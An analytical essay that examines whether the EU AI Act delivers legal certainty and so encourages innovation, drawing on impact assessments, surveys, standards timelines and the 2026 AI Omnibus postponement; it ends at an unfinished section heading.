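# The legal-certainty argument that the EU AI Act encourages innovation

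## What the argument claims and what evidence its authors gave

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission, which drafted it, and the European Parliament, which adopted it jointly with the member states' governments, have defended it partly on economic grounds. Their legal-certainty argument is that clear, binding rules, the same in every member state, let companies predict what the law requires and give customers a reason to trust AI, so that investment and use both rise. The argument is a response to the more familiar view that regulation stifles innovation by making new products slower and more expensive to bring to market. Euronews' *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty* (2025) reports that large technology companies and the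 Trump administration have made that complaint about the AI Act. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness made a version of it from inside the EU.

### The law and the principle

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, lists nine, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The next tier, high-risk systems, includes software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers, and the safety components of products like surgical robots. A company may sell these only if it meets duties on data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. It must also complete a conformity assessment, in which the company itself or an outside body checks that the system complies. Lighter disclosure duties apply to uses such as chatbots and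 deepfakes. Most AI, including spam filters and video games, carries no new duties. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have a separate set of duties.

The duties fall mainly on "providers", who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and to a lesser degree on "deployers", who use one in their work. *Deciphering the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says the law covers all companies that provide or use AI in the EU, wherever they are based. Under Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, the law applies even if only the system's output is used in the Union. Key transparency duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to *AI Act Update*, a notice from Luxembourg's industry federation, FEDIL, while the AI Omnibus, the Act's first substantive amendment, postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

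Legal certainty is a much older idea than any of this. The EU's Court of Justice treats it as a general principle of EU law: rules must be clear and precise, and people must be able to foresee their effects, above all where the rules impose burdens. For a company it means knowing in advance what the law requires. That knowledge can fail in three ways, which gives three tests:

- **Clarity.** Can a company tell from the text whether its product falls under a duty, and what would satisfy the duty?
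- **Uniformity.** Would it get the same answer in Lisbon and in Warsaw?
- **Stability.** Will the answer still hold when a product that took two years to build reaches the market?

Laws can meet one condition for legal certainty and fail another. Twenty-seven national laws could each be clear but differ from one another, and a single European law could change every year. The AI Act's stability has already caused concern. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had warned that delays to the Act could undermine legal certainty.

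### The five premises

The Commission and Parliament never published the argument as a numbered proof, but its steps are easy to pull out of their documents.

1. Unclear law deters companies from building and using AI.
2. Mistrust of AI holds back demand for it.
3. Differing national laws stop small firms from growing across borders.
4. The AI Act cures all three.
5. The gain exceeds the cost.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) states the argument most fully. This study of costs and benefits accompanied the proposal for the Act of 21 April 2021, and it presents the first three premises as Problems 4, 5 and 6.

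Problem 4 is legal uncertainty. Data-protection law, the equality directives, consumer law and product-safety law already applied to AI in 2021, but it was hard to work out how. The maker of a hiring tool and the employer who uses it might each assume that the other had to check it for discrimination. Engineers had no harmonised standard (an official European technical standard) for turning a general principle such as transparency or human oversight into a design. Companies also had to plan for future legislation without knowing what it would contain. According to the Commission, start-ups in this position fail to attract investors, and businesses avoid AI for fear of being held responsible for breaches of fundamental rights.

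Problem 5 is that people who repeatedly see AI endanger or wrong someone will refuse to use it, and companies will not invest in what customers refuse. Companies have a reason to solve this themselves, since their sales suffer, and many had published ethical principles. The Commission thought these could not build trust, because outsiders could not enforce them and consumers did not have time to study them all. A good record might win customers in the long run, but that would favour large companies with a known brand, and in the meantime the failures of careless firms could turn the public against AI as a whole.

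Problem 6 is fragmentation. Each separate national regime adds a cost of entry, which a large company can spread over more sales than a start-up can. The Commission also feared a spiral in which firms move to the state with the lightest rules and sell from there to the rest of the EU, until other states restrict access. In 2021 fragmentation was mostly a forecast. Malta had introduced a voluntary certification scheme, Denmark had a prototype data-ethics seal, and a German expert commission had recommended five tiers of regulation. Belgium, Sweden, the Netherlands and Portugal were among the states considering binding legislation. The Act's main legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, lets the EU harmonise national laws to prevent or remove obstacles to the single market, so the Commission would have had a much weaker claim to legislate without a threat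 of divergence.

For premise 4, the European Commission compared several designs, from a voluntary label to binding rules for every AI system, and chose binding rules for high-risk systems with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It reasoned that a label would be inadequate because it changes nobody's legal position and because customers trust a duty they can enforce in court more than a promise. Under binding rules, it said, developers "would know exactly" which uses count as high-risk, what requirements apply and how to prove compliance. It added that certainty "would nevertheless not be absolute", since fast-moving technology might force changes in the rules. It also conceded that extending the rules to all AI would bring more legal complexity along with more certainty. In one passage the Commission overstated its case, writing that companies which meet the requirements "can be certain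 that their application is lawful", even though data-protection and equality law continue to apply alongside the Act.

The Commission was more cautious about premise 5. It described two opposing effects, with compliance costs making AI projects less attractive and greater uptake making them more so. It estimated that compliance would cost roughly 4–5% of the cost of developing an average system, but its discussion of uptake gives no figure for how much certainty or trust would raise demand. It also acknowledged that companies might shift investment towards uses outside the high-risk list, and that some products might disappear. Its example was recruitment software that is profitable only if the provider doesn't have to stop it from discriminating against women. The Commission wrote that the right not to suffer discrimination prevails over the lost business in such a case. The case for the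 Act therefore never rested on economics alone, and the Act has not always failed when it removes a product from the market.

The same reasoning appears in the legal texts, in less detail. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which introduced the proposal, states that it aims to give people the confidence to take up AI while encouraging businesses to develop it. Legal certainty "to facilitate investment and innovation" is one of the proposal's four specific objectives. The adopted Act includes similar reasoning in its recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law. Recital 1 pairs the uptake of trustworthy AI with support for innovation, recital 3 warns that diverging national rules may fragment the market and reduce legal certainty, and recital 6 mentions the need to build trust. None of the recitals quantifies the gain or the cost.

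Parliament first approached the argument through ethics. In October 2020 it adopted resolutions on AI covering ethics, liability and copyright. According to the European Commission's summary, the ethics resolution asked for legislation that would harness the benefits of AI and protect ethical principles, and it included a draft regulation. By April 2021 the economic reasoning was more prominent. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), its summary of the Commission's proposal, gives differing national rules and the loss of legal certainty as grounds for acting. When members adopted the Act on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions, Parliament's announcement put protection first, describing a law to protect fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law while boosting innovation and making Europe a leader in the field.

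Virkkunen gave the most recent restatement at the RAID Conference, a meeting on technology regulation that its director, Avison, had scheduled for 28 and 29 September 2026 in Brussels. Uuk (2026), summarising a POLITICO report in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, writes that she acknowledged that Washington opposes international rules on innovation grounds and replied that pro-innovation regulation builds the trust on which innovation depends. Her reply restates premise 2, but only for regulation that is pro-innovation. Few people would deny that such regulation helps innovation; the dispute is over whether the AI Act is an example of it. She had earlier been less confident about legal certainty. In Lisbon in November 2025, more than a year after the Act entered into force, she told Euronews that the technical standards were not ready and that the Commission had to look at "how we can create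 legal certainty for our industries".

### What the surveys asked

The evidence for premises 1 and 2 came largely from opinion surveys. In the main one, Ipsos polled 9,640 companies in 30 European countries for the European Commission in 2020. Of these companies, 69% named a "need for new laws or regulation" as an obstacle to adopting AI. The Commission read this as support for premise 1.

The answer is ambiguous, though. A company that names this obstacle may want to use AI but find no rules on how to do so lawfully. It may find that existing law forbids its plan and be waiting for that law to be relaxed. Or it may expect a new law and worry about the cost of complying. Only the first kind of company clearly wants what the AI Act offers, and the third is evidence against the argument. The breakdown by size does not help much. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) were more likely than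 large companies to say this was no barrier at all, yet the smallest firms were the most likely to call it a major one (31% of those with five to nine employees).

A survey of 500 German companies by TÜV, the technical inspection association, came closer to asking what companies think of regulation. Of these companies, 42% expected legal challenges from using AI and 87% favoured a risk-based approach to regulating it. But 54% also thought that regulation of AI inhibits innovation, a result that the Commission reported in a footnote. If both percentages refer to the same 500 companies, at least 41% of them held both views at once. There is nothing contradictory in that. A company can prefer rules aimed at risky uses over rules aimed at everything and still expect any rules to slow it down. The 87% therefore says a good deal about the form companies wanted regulation to take, and little about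 whether they expected it to make them more inventive. (TÜV's member organisations also earn their living from inspection and certification, so they have an interest in the result.)

The main figure given for premise 2 was that 65% of companies in the Ipsos poll named a lack of trust among citizens as an obstacle. The question is clearer than the one about laws, but it measures what companies believe about citizens. The detailed results also fit poorly with the Commission's argument that mistrust hits SMEs hardest because they have no famous brand to reassure customers. Between 41% and 43% of SMEs said that lack of trust was *not* an obstacle, against only 34% of large companies, so large companies were more worried. The figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. If at most 59% of SMEs and 66% of large companies saw an obstacle, an overall figure of 65% would require a sample made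 up almost entirely of large companies.

The Commission also cited polls of the public. In a survey by the European consumer organisation BEUC, about 56% of consumers in nine member states had low trust in public authorities to control AI effectively. In a poll by the technology company Tieto, 12% of respondents in Sweden and Finland trusted private companies to deal with the ethical dilemmas of AI, and 77% wanted ethical guidelines and regulation to bind developers. These results are decent evidence that mistrust existed and that people wanted rules, but weaker evidence that rules would lead people to use more AI, since neither poll measured what people would do once a law was in place. The BEUC result also points to a difficulty, because the AI Act relies on public authorities for enforcement, and most of those consumers had low trust in them to control AI.

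### Parliament's estimate of the gain

The argument draws on a 2020 estimate by the European Parliament's research service that a common EU framework on the ethics of AI could bring €294.9 billion in additional GDP and 4.6 million additional jobs by 2030. The European Commission cited this estimate under Problem 5, as part of its case that mistrust is costly. According to a footnote elsewhere in the Commission's document, the estimate compares a common framework with fragmented national action.

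The number is an estimate of what member states would gain by regulating AI together, assuming that they would otherwise regulate it separately. It bears on premise 3. It does not compare regulation with no regulation, so it does not address the objection that neither the EU nor its member states should legislate. It also predates the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, so it is not an estimate of the Act itself.

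The Commission's estimate of compliance costs and the estimate of the benefit by Parliament's researchers also use different baselines, so subtracting one from the other would mean little. The Commission assumed no new national laws, while Parliament's researchers assumed widespread ones. Without those laws, most of the €294.9 billion benefit would disappear. If every member state had legislated, the Commission's cost figure would be too high, because companies would have paid to comply with national rules anyway. The Commission made this last point in the Act's favour.

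### An example with invented figures

A calculation with made-up figures shows how the premises depend on one another. A company is considering a recruitment tool that costs €1m to build and will earn €1.6m if it is lawful. The law is unclear, and the company's lawyers see a 40% chance that a court or regulator will rule the tool unlawful, in which case it earns nothing. On average the tool would earn 60% of €1.6m, or €0.96m, which is €0.04m less than it costs to build, so the company does not build it.

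The average profit from a tool is (1 − *p*)*R* − *C* − *k*, where *p* is the chance of an adverse ruling, *R* is the revenue if the tool is lawful, *C* is the cost of building the tool and *k* is the cost of complying.

| Situation | Cost of complying | Chance of being ruled unlawful | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear law | none | 40% | −€0.04m |
| Clear, cheap rules | €0.2m | 0% | +€0.4m |
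| Clear, expensive rules | €0.7m | 0% | −€0.1m |
| Cheap rules that leave the doubt in place | €0.2m | 40% | −€0.24m |

The second row supports the legal-certainty argument most strongly, because the company pays €0.2m more than before but now has a reason to build. The other two regimes leave it worse off than the unclear law did, one because compliance costs too much and the other because the company pays for certainty it does not get. The argument therefore holds only if the rules are both clear enough and cheap enough. By the formula, perfectly clear rules must cost this company less than €0.6m, and rules that cost it €0.2m must reduce the doubt from 40% to below 25%.

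Greater trust could raise the company's revenue. If the doubt stays at 40% and compliance costs €0.2m, the tool is profitable only if customers' greater confidence lifts its potential revenue by more than a quarter, from €1.6m to above €2m. Differences between national rules would add to the company's costs. Suppose it must sell in three countries to earn its €1.6m, and each has clear rules of its own that cost €0.2m to meet. Compliance then costs €0.6m, which eliminates the profit, although the same expense would be minor for a rival with ten times the sales.

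## Whether the Act gives companies clear and uniform rules

Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, asked companies and civil-society groups how they were coping with the AI Act. One interviewee, Carsten Kraus, said a typical small customer wants a camera to watch the face of whoever stands at a machine, so that the machine can stop automatically. He said such customers are completely unsure whether the EU allows this. In 2021 the Commission promised that developers "would know exactly" what the law required of them. The camera is a good test of that promise because it involves nearly every part of the Act.

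### Deciding what the product is

The Act applies only to an "AI system", which Article 3 defines as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Software trained on examples to read faces clearly qualifies, but other cases are harder. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 place some uses of long-established statistical methods, including logistic regression, outside the definition. Many banks score borrowers with logistic regression, and credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list, so a bank could study the guidelines and still not know whether the Act covers its scoring model.

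The camera's maker must then check the bans. The Act prohibits emotion recognition at work but makes an exception for medical and safety reasons, and under its recitals fatigue and pain do not count as emotions. The European Commission has also published guidelines on the bans, with legal explanations and examples. A manufacturer who read these texts in autumn 2025 could have worked out that the ban does not reach a genuine safety camera. Some of the uncertainty that companies report is therefore unfamiliarity with the law. (One interviewee put the Act at about a thousand pages. It takes up 144 in the Official Journal.)

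Deciding whether a system is high-risk is more difficult. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs assessment by an outside body. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes emotion recognition, recruitment and credit scoring. The camera could qualify either way.

The EU's legislators conceded in the recitals to the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that the Act's original definition of a safety component "does not provide the necessary clarity" and risked making too many systems high-risk. They now tie a safety function to the provider's intention to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Convenience, automation, performance and ordinary quality control do not count. For example, a camera that stops a press to protect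 the operator's hands has a safety function, but one that rejects badly finished parts does not. The change makes the definition clearer, but it came almost two years after the Act entered into force.

Article 6(3) exempts a system listed in Annex III from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify. Companies decide for themselves whether a system qualifies, record their reasoning and register the system, and an authority can later ask to see the record. A company that has misclassified its system may learn of the mistake only after the product is on sale. Civil-society interviewees worried instead that vague wording would let companies opt out of duties they should have.

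The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by February 2026. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026) reported that the Commission missed the deadline. The Commission released a draft on 19 May, with examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk (European Commission, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). It has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to a compliance-software vendor's guide, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). Even the final version will not guarantee how the Act is interpreted. The general part of the draft, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can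 interpret the Act with authority.

### How often companies cannot tell

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 study of the draft Act. The appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that promotes trustworthy AI in business, tried to classify 106 company AI systems. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not, and could not decide about the remaining 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5–15% across the market. Legislators have since settled the Article 6(3) exit and rewritten the definition of a safety component, and the sample was never representative, so the 40% is not a current estimate for the market. Repeating the exercise on the amended text would test premise 4 directly and with little effort.

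The study by Hacker and colleagues is more recent but gives no such rate. They held 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants, chosen to cover a wide range of industries and views. This method can identify kinds of problems but can't measure how common they are. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the work, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it.

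The companies generally liked the Act's risk-based design but struggled to apply it. Some did not know which risk category they fell into, which affected their budgets and sales cycles, and some avoided high-risk products. Doreen Soeder of the medical-software company Tiplu described tenders that required bidders to promise that their products met, and would continue to meet, all "legal requirements that may apply". Maria Zerhusen of the recruitment-technology company Empion complained that firms that took the law seriously were spending heavily while others ignored it because there were no authorities to enforce it. But she also said that the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that Empion had always regarded the documentation they required as good engineering.

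The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, praised the Act's "clear definitions that ensure legal certainty" but also described a "compliance dilemma" over how to test for bias without breaking data-protection law. The two remarks are compatible, because a law can be clear in general and still leave a company unsure how to comply with it for a particular product.

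### What counts as compliance

If the camera does turn out to be high-risk, the Act requires its maker to ensure "appropriate" accuracy and security and to reduce the risks until what remains is "acceptable". The Centre for European Reform's *Implementing the AI Act*, by Zach Meyers, defends this loose wording on the grounds that inflexible rules suit AI badly, while a term like "appropriate" lets the requirements rise as the technology improves. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the precision, so the high-risk rules are only as clear as those standards. A product that complies with one gets a presumption of conformity, which, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, "shifts the regulatory burden of proof" to the authorities.

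The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, for these standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to an October 2026 briefing by the European Parliament's research service. To speed up the work, they decided that a draft that passes its public enquiry can skip the usual formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. Companies then get the standard sooner, but comments from the enquiry must wait for the next version, which the committee starts preparing straight after publication.

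The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), says it "changes everything". The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision, according to *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's policy database. The table combines that date with the drafts listed in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, and the consultation dates given by DIN (2026), the German standards institute.

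| Subject | Standard | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Presumption of conformity since 14 October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German public enquiry closed on 11 November |
| Datasets and bias | prEN 18284, prEN 18283 | In development |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1–3 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
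| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

EN 18286 helps a company organise its responsibilities, documentation and controls over a product's life, but it sets no limit on missed warnings for the camera's maker. For most of the technical duties, companies can still rely only on the Act's general wording, draft standards and their own judgement.

### Overlapping laws and the Draghi report

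The camera also films workers, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, applies. So does product-safety law, because the camera is part of a machine. Interviewees told Hacker and colleagues about several collisions of this kind:

- The online bank N26 estimated that the AI Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with a German risk-management rule that it already follows.
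- BMW said that the AI Act and the GDPR define "biometric data" differently, so the same data may fall into different categories.
- Medical-device law requires clinical evidence before a product receives its CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, while the AI Act appears to imply the reverse order.
- SAP expected to report a single incident separately under the AI Act, the Data Act and cybersecurity law.

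N26 resents the cost of meeting duplicate requirements, but it knows what it must do. The contradiction facing the device maker is a problem of legal certainty, because the company may be unable to tell how to obey both laws at once.

To test whether an AI system treats ethnic groups differently, a company usually needs data on ethnicity, which has special protection under the GDPR. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases. The AI Omnibus extended this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI, where strictly necessary. It also gave the Commission power to limit AI Act duties where product law already protects people equally well. Companies will benefit only once the Commission uses this power, product by product.

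Mario Draghi's September 2024 report, *The future of European competitiveness*, calls the ambitions of the GDPR and the AI Act commendable but warns that their complexity, and the risk of overlaps and inconsistencies, can undermine AI development by European companies. According to Draghi, member states apply and enforce the GDPR differently, and parts of it overlap or may conflict with the AI Act. He warns that the resulting uncertainty could shut European companies out of early AI innovations and put heavier burdens on researchers. He recommends simplifying the rules, enforcing the GDPR uniformly and removing its overlaps with the AI Act. The report also counts around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks.

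A harsher line, "we are killing our companies", is often linked to Draghi. The Centre for European Reform attributes it to his report, but the passage on the AI Act doesn't contain it and is much milder.

Draghi's report treats uncertainty as a problem that harmonisation can solve, so it shares the Commission's view that legal certainty is valuable. However, it disputes premise 4, that the Act provides this certainty. It also describes an unavoidable trade-off between strong safeguards in advance and lighter rules that promote investment, which would remain even if every rule were perfectly clear. The report's criticism of the GDPR had more evidence to support it than its criticism of the AI Act, because companies had lived with the GDPR for six years, while the AI Act had been in force for about six weeks.

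### Where guidance has worked

The best evidence that the Act gives companies clear rules comes from general-purpose AI models. Providers' duties began to apply in August 2025, before any harmonised standard existed, and the Act provided for a code of practice to fill the gap. Independent experts drafted the code with the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, after consulting nearly a thousand interested parties. The final version, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models.

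Signing the code is voluntary. A provider that signs can demonstrate compliance with the Act by adhering to the code, and the Commission concentrates on checking that it does. A provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance in its own way and can expect more requests for information. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainties and went beyond the Act.

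In a speech in September 2025, Draghi said that the code and the Commission's guidelines had clarified responsibilities, though he still called the Act a source of uncertainty and asked for a pause in the high-risk rules. Because he is a critic of the Act, his remark is good evidence that the EU can turn broad duties into usable instructions when it completes the supporting guidance.

The code does not, however, carry the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would, and Parliament's research service noted that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. Parts of the code also need explaining. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the code, covers only one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing serious risks. Its legal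 analysis and checklist focus on one measure where "the need for clarification is greatest".

A company that substantially retrains someone else's model can become a provider itself. BMW asked who must then supply the copyright policy or the evidence of cybersecurity, since only the original developer has the necessary information.

### One law and many authorities

The Act starts with a large advantage in uniformity because it is a regulation and applies directly in every member state, whereas governments must first write a directive into national law. SAP told Hacker and colleagues that a multinational finds it easier to comply with one act than with 27, and contrasted the EU with the United States, where each state is taking its own approach.

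But national authorities do most of the enforcing. Each state names one or more market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, and notifying authorities, which oversee the bodies that assess products. The Centre for European Reform, writing while the code of practice was still in draft, warned that one country might choose its data-protection agency and another its product-safety regulator, which would have different priorities. In the camera example, a data-protection agency might worry about filming workers' faces, and a machinery inspector about the camera failing to stop the press. The think tank also expected disputes over jurisdiction where several authorities share the work within one country. It suggested either a single national enforcer, as Spain planned, or a quick way to settle disagreements.

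The GDPR is a discouraging precedent because it is also a single regulation, yet national authorities have applied it differently. Under the AI Act, an authority that restricts a product sold in several countries must notify the other authorities, and the Commission settles any objection. This can correct a divergent decision, but only after an authority has acted against the product, so it gives little help to a company planning a launch.

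In autumn 2025 Zerhusen said that Germany and many other states had not yet legally established their authorities. The legislators who adopted the AI Omnibus also said that delays in national governance had made compliance harder than expected. They responded partly by giving the AI Office sole supervision, with some exceptions, of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and of AI embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. A company like Google, with its own models and platforms, can therefore deal with one supervisor for many of its products. A start-up that builds on another company's model remains under national authorities, even though the Commission's original case for harmonisation rested heavily on small firms.

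Regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under official supervision, could vary in the same way. Every member state must have at least one in operation by August 2027. A company that follows the sandbox's plan and guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act and can use the final report as evidence of compliance. If one country runs a well-staffed sandbox and another a token one, companies under the same law will have unequal chances of getting guidance. The Commission can now set common rules for how sandboxes are governed, and the AI Office may open one at EU level for the systems it supervises.

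### Twenty-seven liability laws

Even a company that satisfies every authority may face a lawsuit from someone its product has harmed. The AI Act contains no rules on compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

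Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the directive, objected that dropping it left AI liability to 27 different national systems, which harmed start-ups and smaller firms. His objection supports premise 3, because if differing national laws deter small companies from selling across borders, dropping a common liability law in the name of competitiveness removes one of the benefits harmonisation was meant to have.

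The loss was smaller than "27 regimes" suggests. The directive would have aligned rules of evidence, but national courts would still have decided what counts as fault and how much compensation to award, and states could have kept rules more favourable to victims. The EU has also revised its Product Liability Directive, which now treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write the revised directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Under it, a worker injured because the camera failed to stop the press can claim against the manufacturer without proving fault. It does not cover discrimination as such, so someone wrongly rejected by a recruitment tool must still rely largely on national law, and the tool's maker has to check that law in each country where it sells.

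## Whether postponing and amending the rules helps or harms certainty

Suppose a company began a two-year project to build a recruitment tool on 1 August 2024, the day the AI Act entered into force. Under the Act, the high-risk duties would start on 2 August 2026, just as the product was ready. On 27 July 2026, six days before that date, an amendment postponed the start to 2 December 2027. The Act did not give this company stable rules, but keeping the original date might have been no better for it.

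Under the old date, the company would have owed duties that it could not interpret precisely, because most of the standards were unfinished, and in some countries it would have had no authority to ask. The delay avoided that problem but gave the company less reason to trust any other date in the Act. It also penalised early preparation, because a rival that had done nothing since 2024 got the same 16 extra months without having spent any money on preparing.

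### From refusal to proposal

In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They complained of unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU rules. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied within days that there would be no pause or grace period, because the deadlines were set in law. His reply also appealed to legal certainty, since companies can plan around a deadline only if the authorities keep to it.

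Draghi joined the call for a pause in his speech of 16 September 2025. Markeviciute, in *Five takeaways for tech from Draghi's speech*, quotes him as calling the Act "another source of uncertainty", after the GDPR. He said the first rules, including the bans, had caused no major complications, but he wanted to pause the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks". He could learn little about those drawbacks during a pause, though, because no company would be working under the high-risk rules.

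On 10 November 2025, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the draft reform contained no delay to the AI rules, but the proposal that the Commission published nine days later included one. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) says that starting on time would raise costs and slow innovation, because member states had been slow to designate authorities and the bodies that assess products, and companies lacked standards, guidance and compliance tools. Unlike Draghi, who had doubted the rules themselves, the Commission said only that the support for them was late.

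Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act for Parliament, thought the debate put too much blame on the standards. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (2025), she points out that standards are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways, while the Act cannot work without national enforcement structures. She is right about what the law needs in order to apply, but without standards companies must rely on the Act's loose wording, and small companies are less able to work out what it requires.

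### A conditional start or a fixed date

The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties begin only after it had formally decided that adequate support was available. Duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, would start six months after that decision, and duties for AI in regulated products 12 months after it. If no decision came, the Annex III duties would start on 2 December 2027 and the product duties on 2 August 2028.

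This design guarantees companies some notice and makes them less likely to face duties they have no means of meeting, but it leaves them without a fixed date. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called the result "a moving target". In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's two data-protection bodies, asked whether a moveable deadline undermines legal certainty, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*.

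Caroli also saw a problem with incentives, because companies help write the standards, and one that wanted the latest possible start would have a reason to slow the work down. The condition was loose enough that the Commission could perhaps have started the countdown with guidelines alone, since the support "may include" standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines.

The doubt about when the duties would begin had limits. If the Commission had declared the support adequate on the day the reform took effect, 27 July 2026, the Annex III duties would have begun in late January 2027, about ten months before the final date. For AI in products, the gap would have been about a year. Such an early decision was unlikely because most standards were still in development that autumn, but a careful company would have had to prepare for it.

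Parliament and the member states' governments preferred certainty about the date. In their compromise of May 2026, which A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarises, they replaced the conditional start with fixed dates. These were the latest start dates the Commission had proposed, so the compromise only removed the possibility of an earlier start.

| Duties | Original start | Commission's proposal | AI Omnibus |
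|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | Six months after a decision, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a decision, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | Six months' grace | 2 December 2026 |
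| Telling users that they are dealing with AI; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | No change | No change |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |

Fixed dates are easier to plan around, but if the standards are still missing in late 2027, companies will face the same dilemma again. In the recitals, the European Union's legislators ask the Commission to have support ready "in due time" to ensure legal certainty and avoid further delays, but the new dates apply even if it doesn't. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance on monitoring products after sale, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

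### Eight months with two possible deadlines

A proposal to delay a law has no legal effect until legislators adopt it, so from 19 November 2025 until 27 July 2026 companies had one deadline in law and a later one in a bill. The Commission wanted to spare companies from duties that applied before the standards existed, but *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), by the Irish law firm William Fry, noted that nobody knew when the standards would be ready or whether the reform would pass. In December 2025 the firm told clients to keep working towards August 2026. Companies that followed this sensible advice spent money to meet a deadline that the Commission was trying to postpone.

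Caroli thought the Commission could have avoided much of this by putting the new dates into a separate "quick fix" and negotiating everything else afterwards. She believed legislators could pass such a fix in as little as a couple of months. Instead, the Commission tied the dates to disputed changes on sensitive data, staff training and registration. If the talks overran, the original rules would apply for a few months and then stop. CADE wondered whether authorities might, during those months, pursue infringements that legislators would later pardon.

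The talks narrowly met the deadline. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the governments, gave final approval on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The Official Journal published it on 24 July. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so banks had reason to welcome the extra time, and Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that they did.

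### The rule-of-law objection

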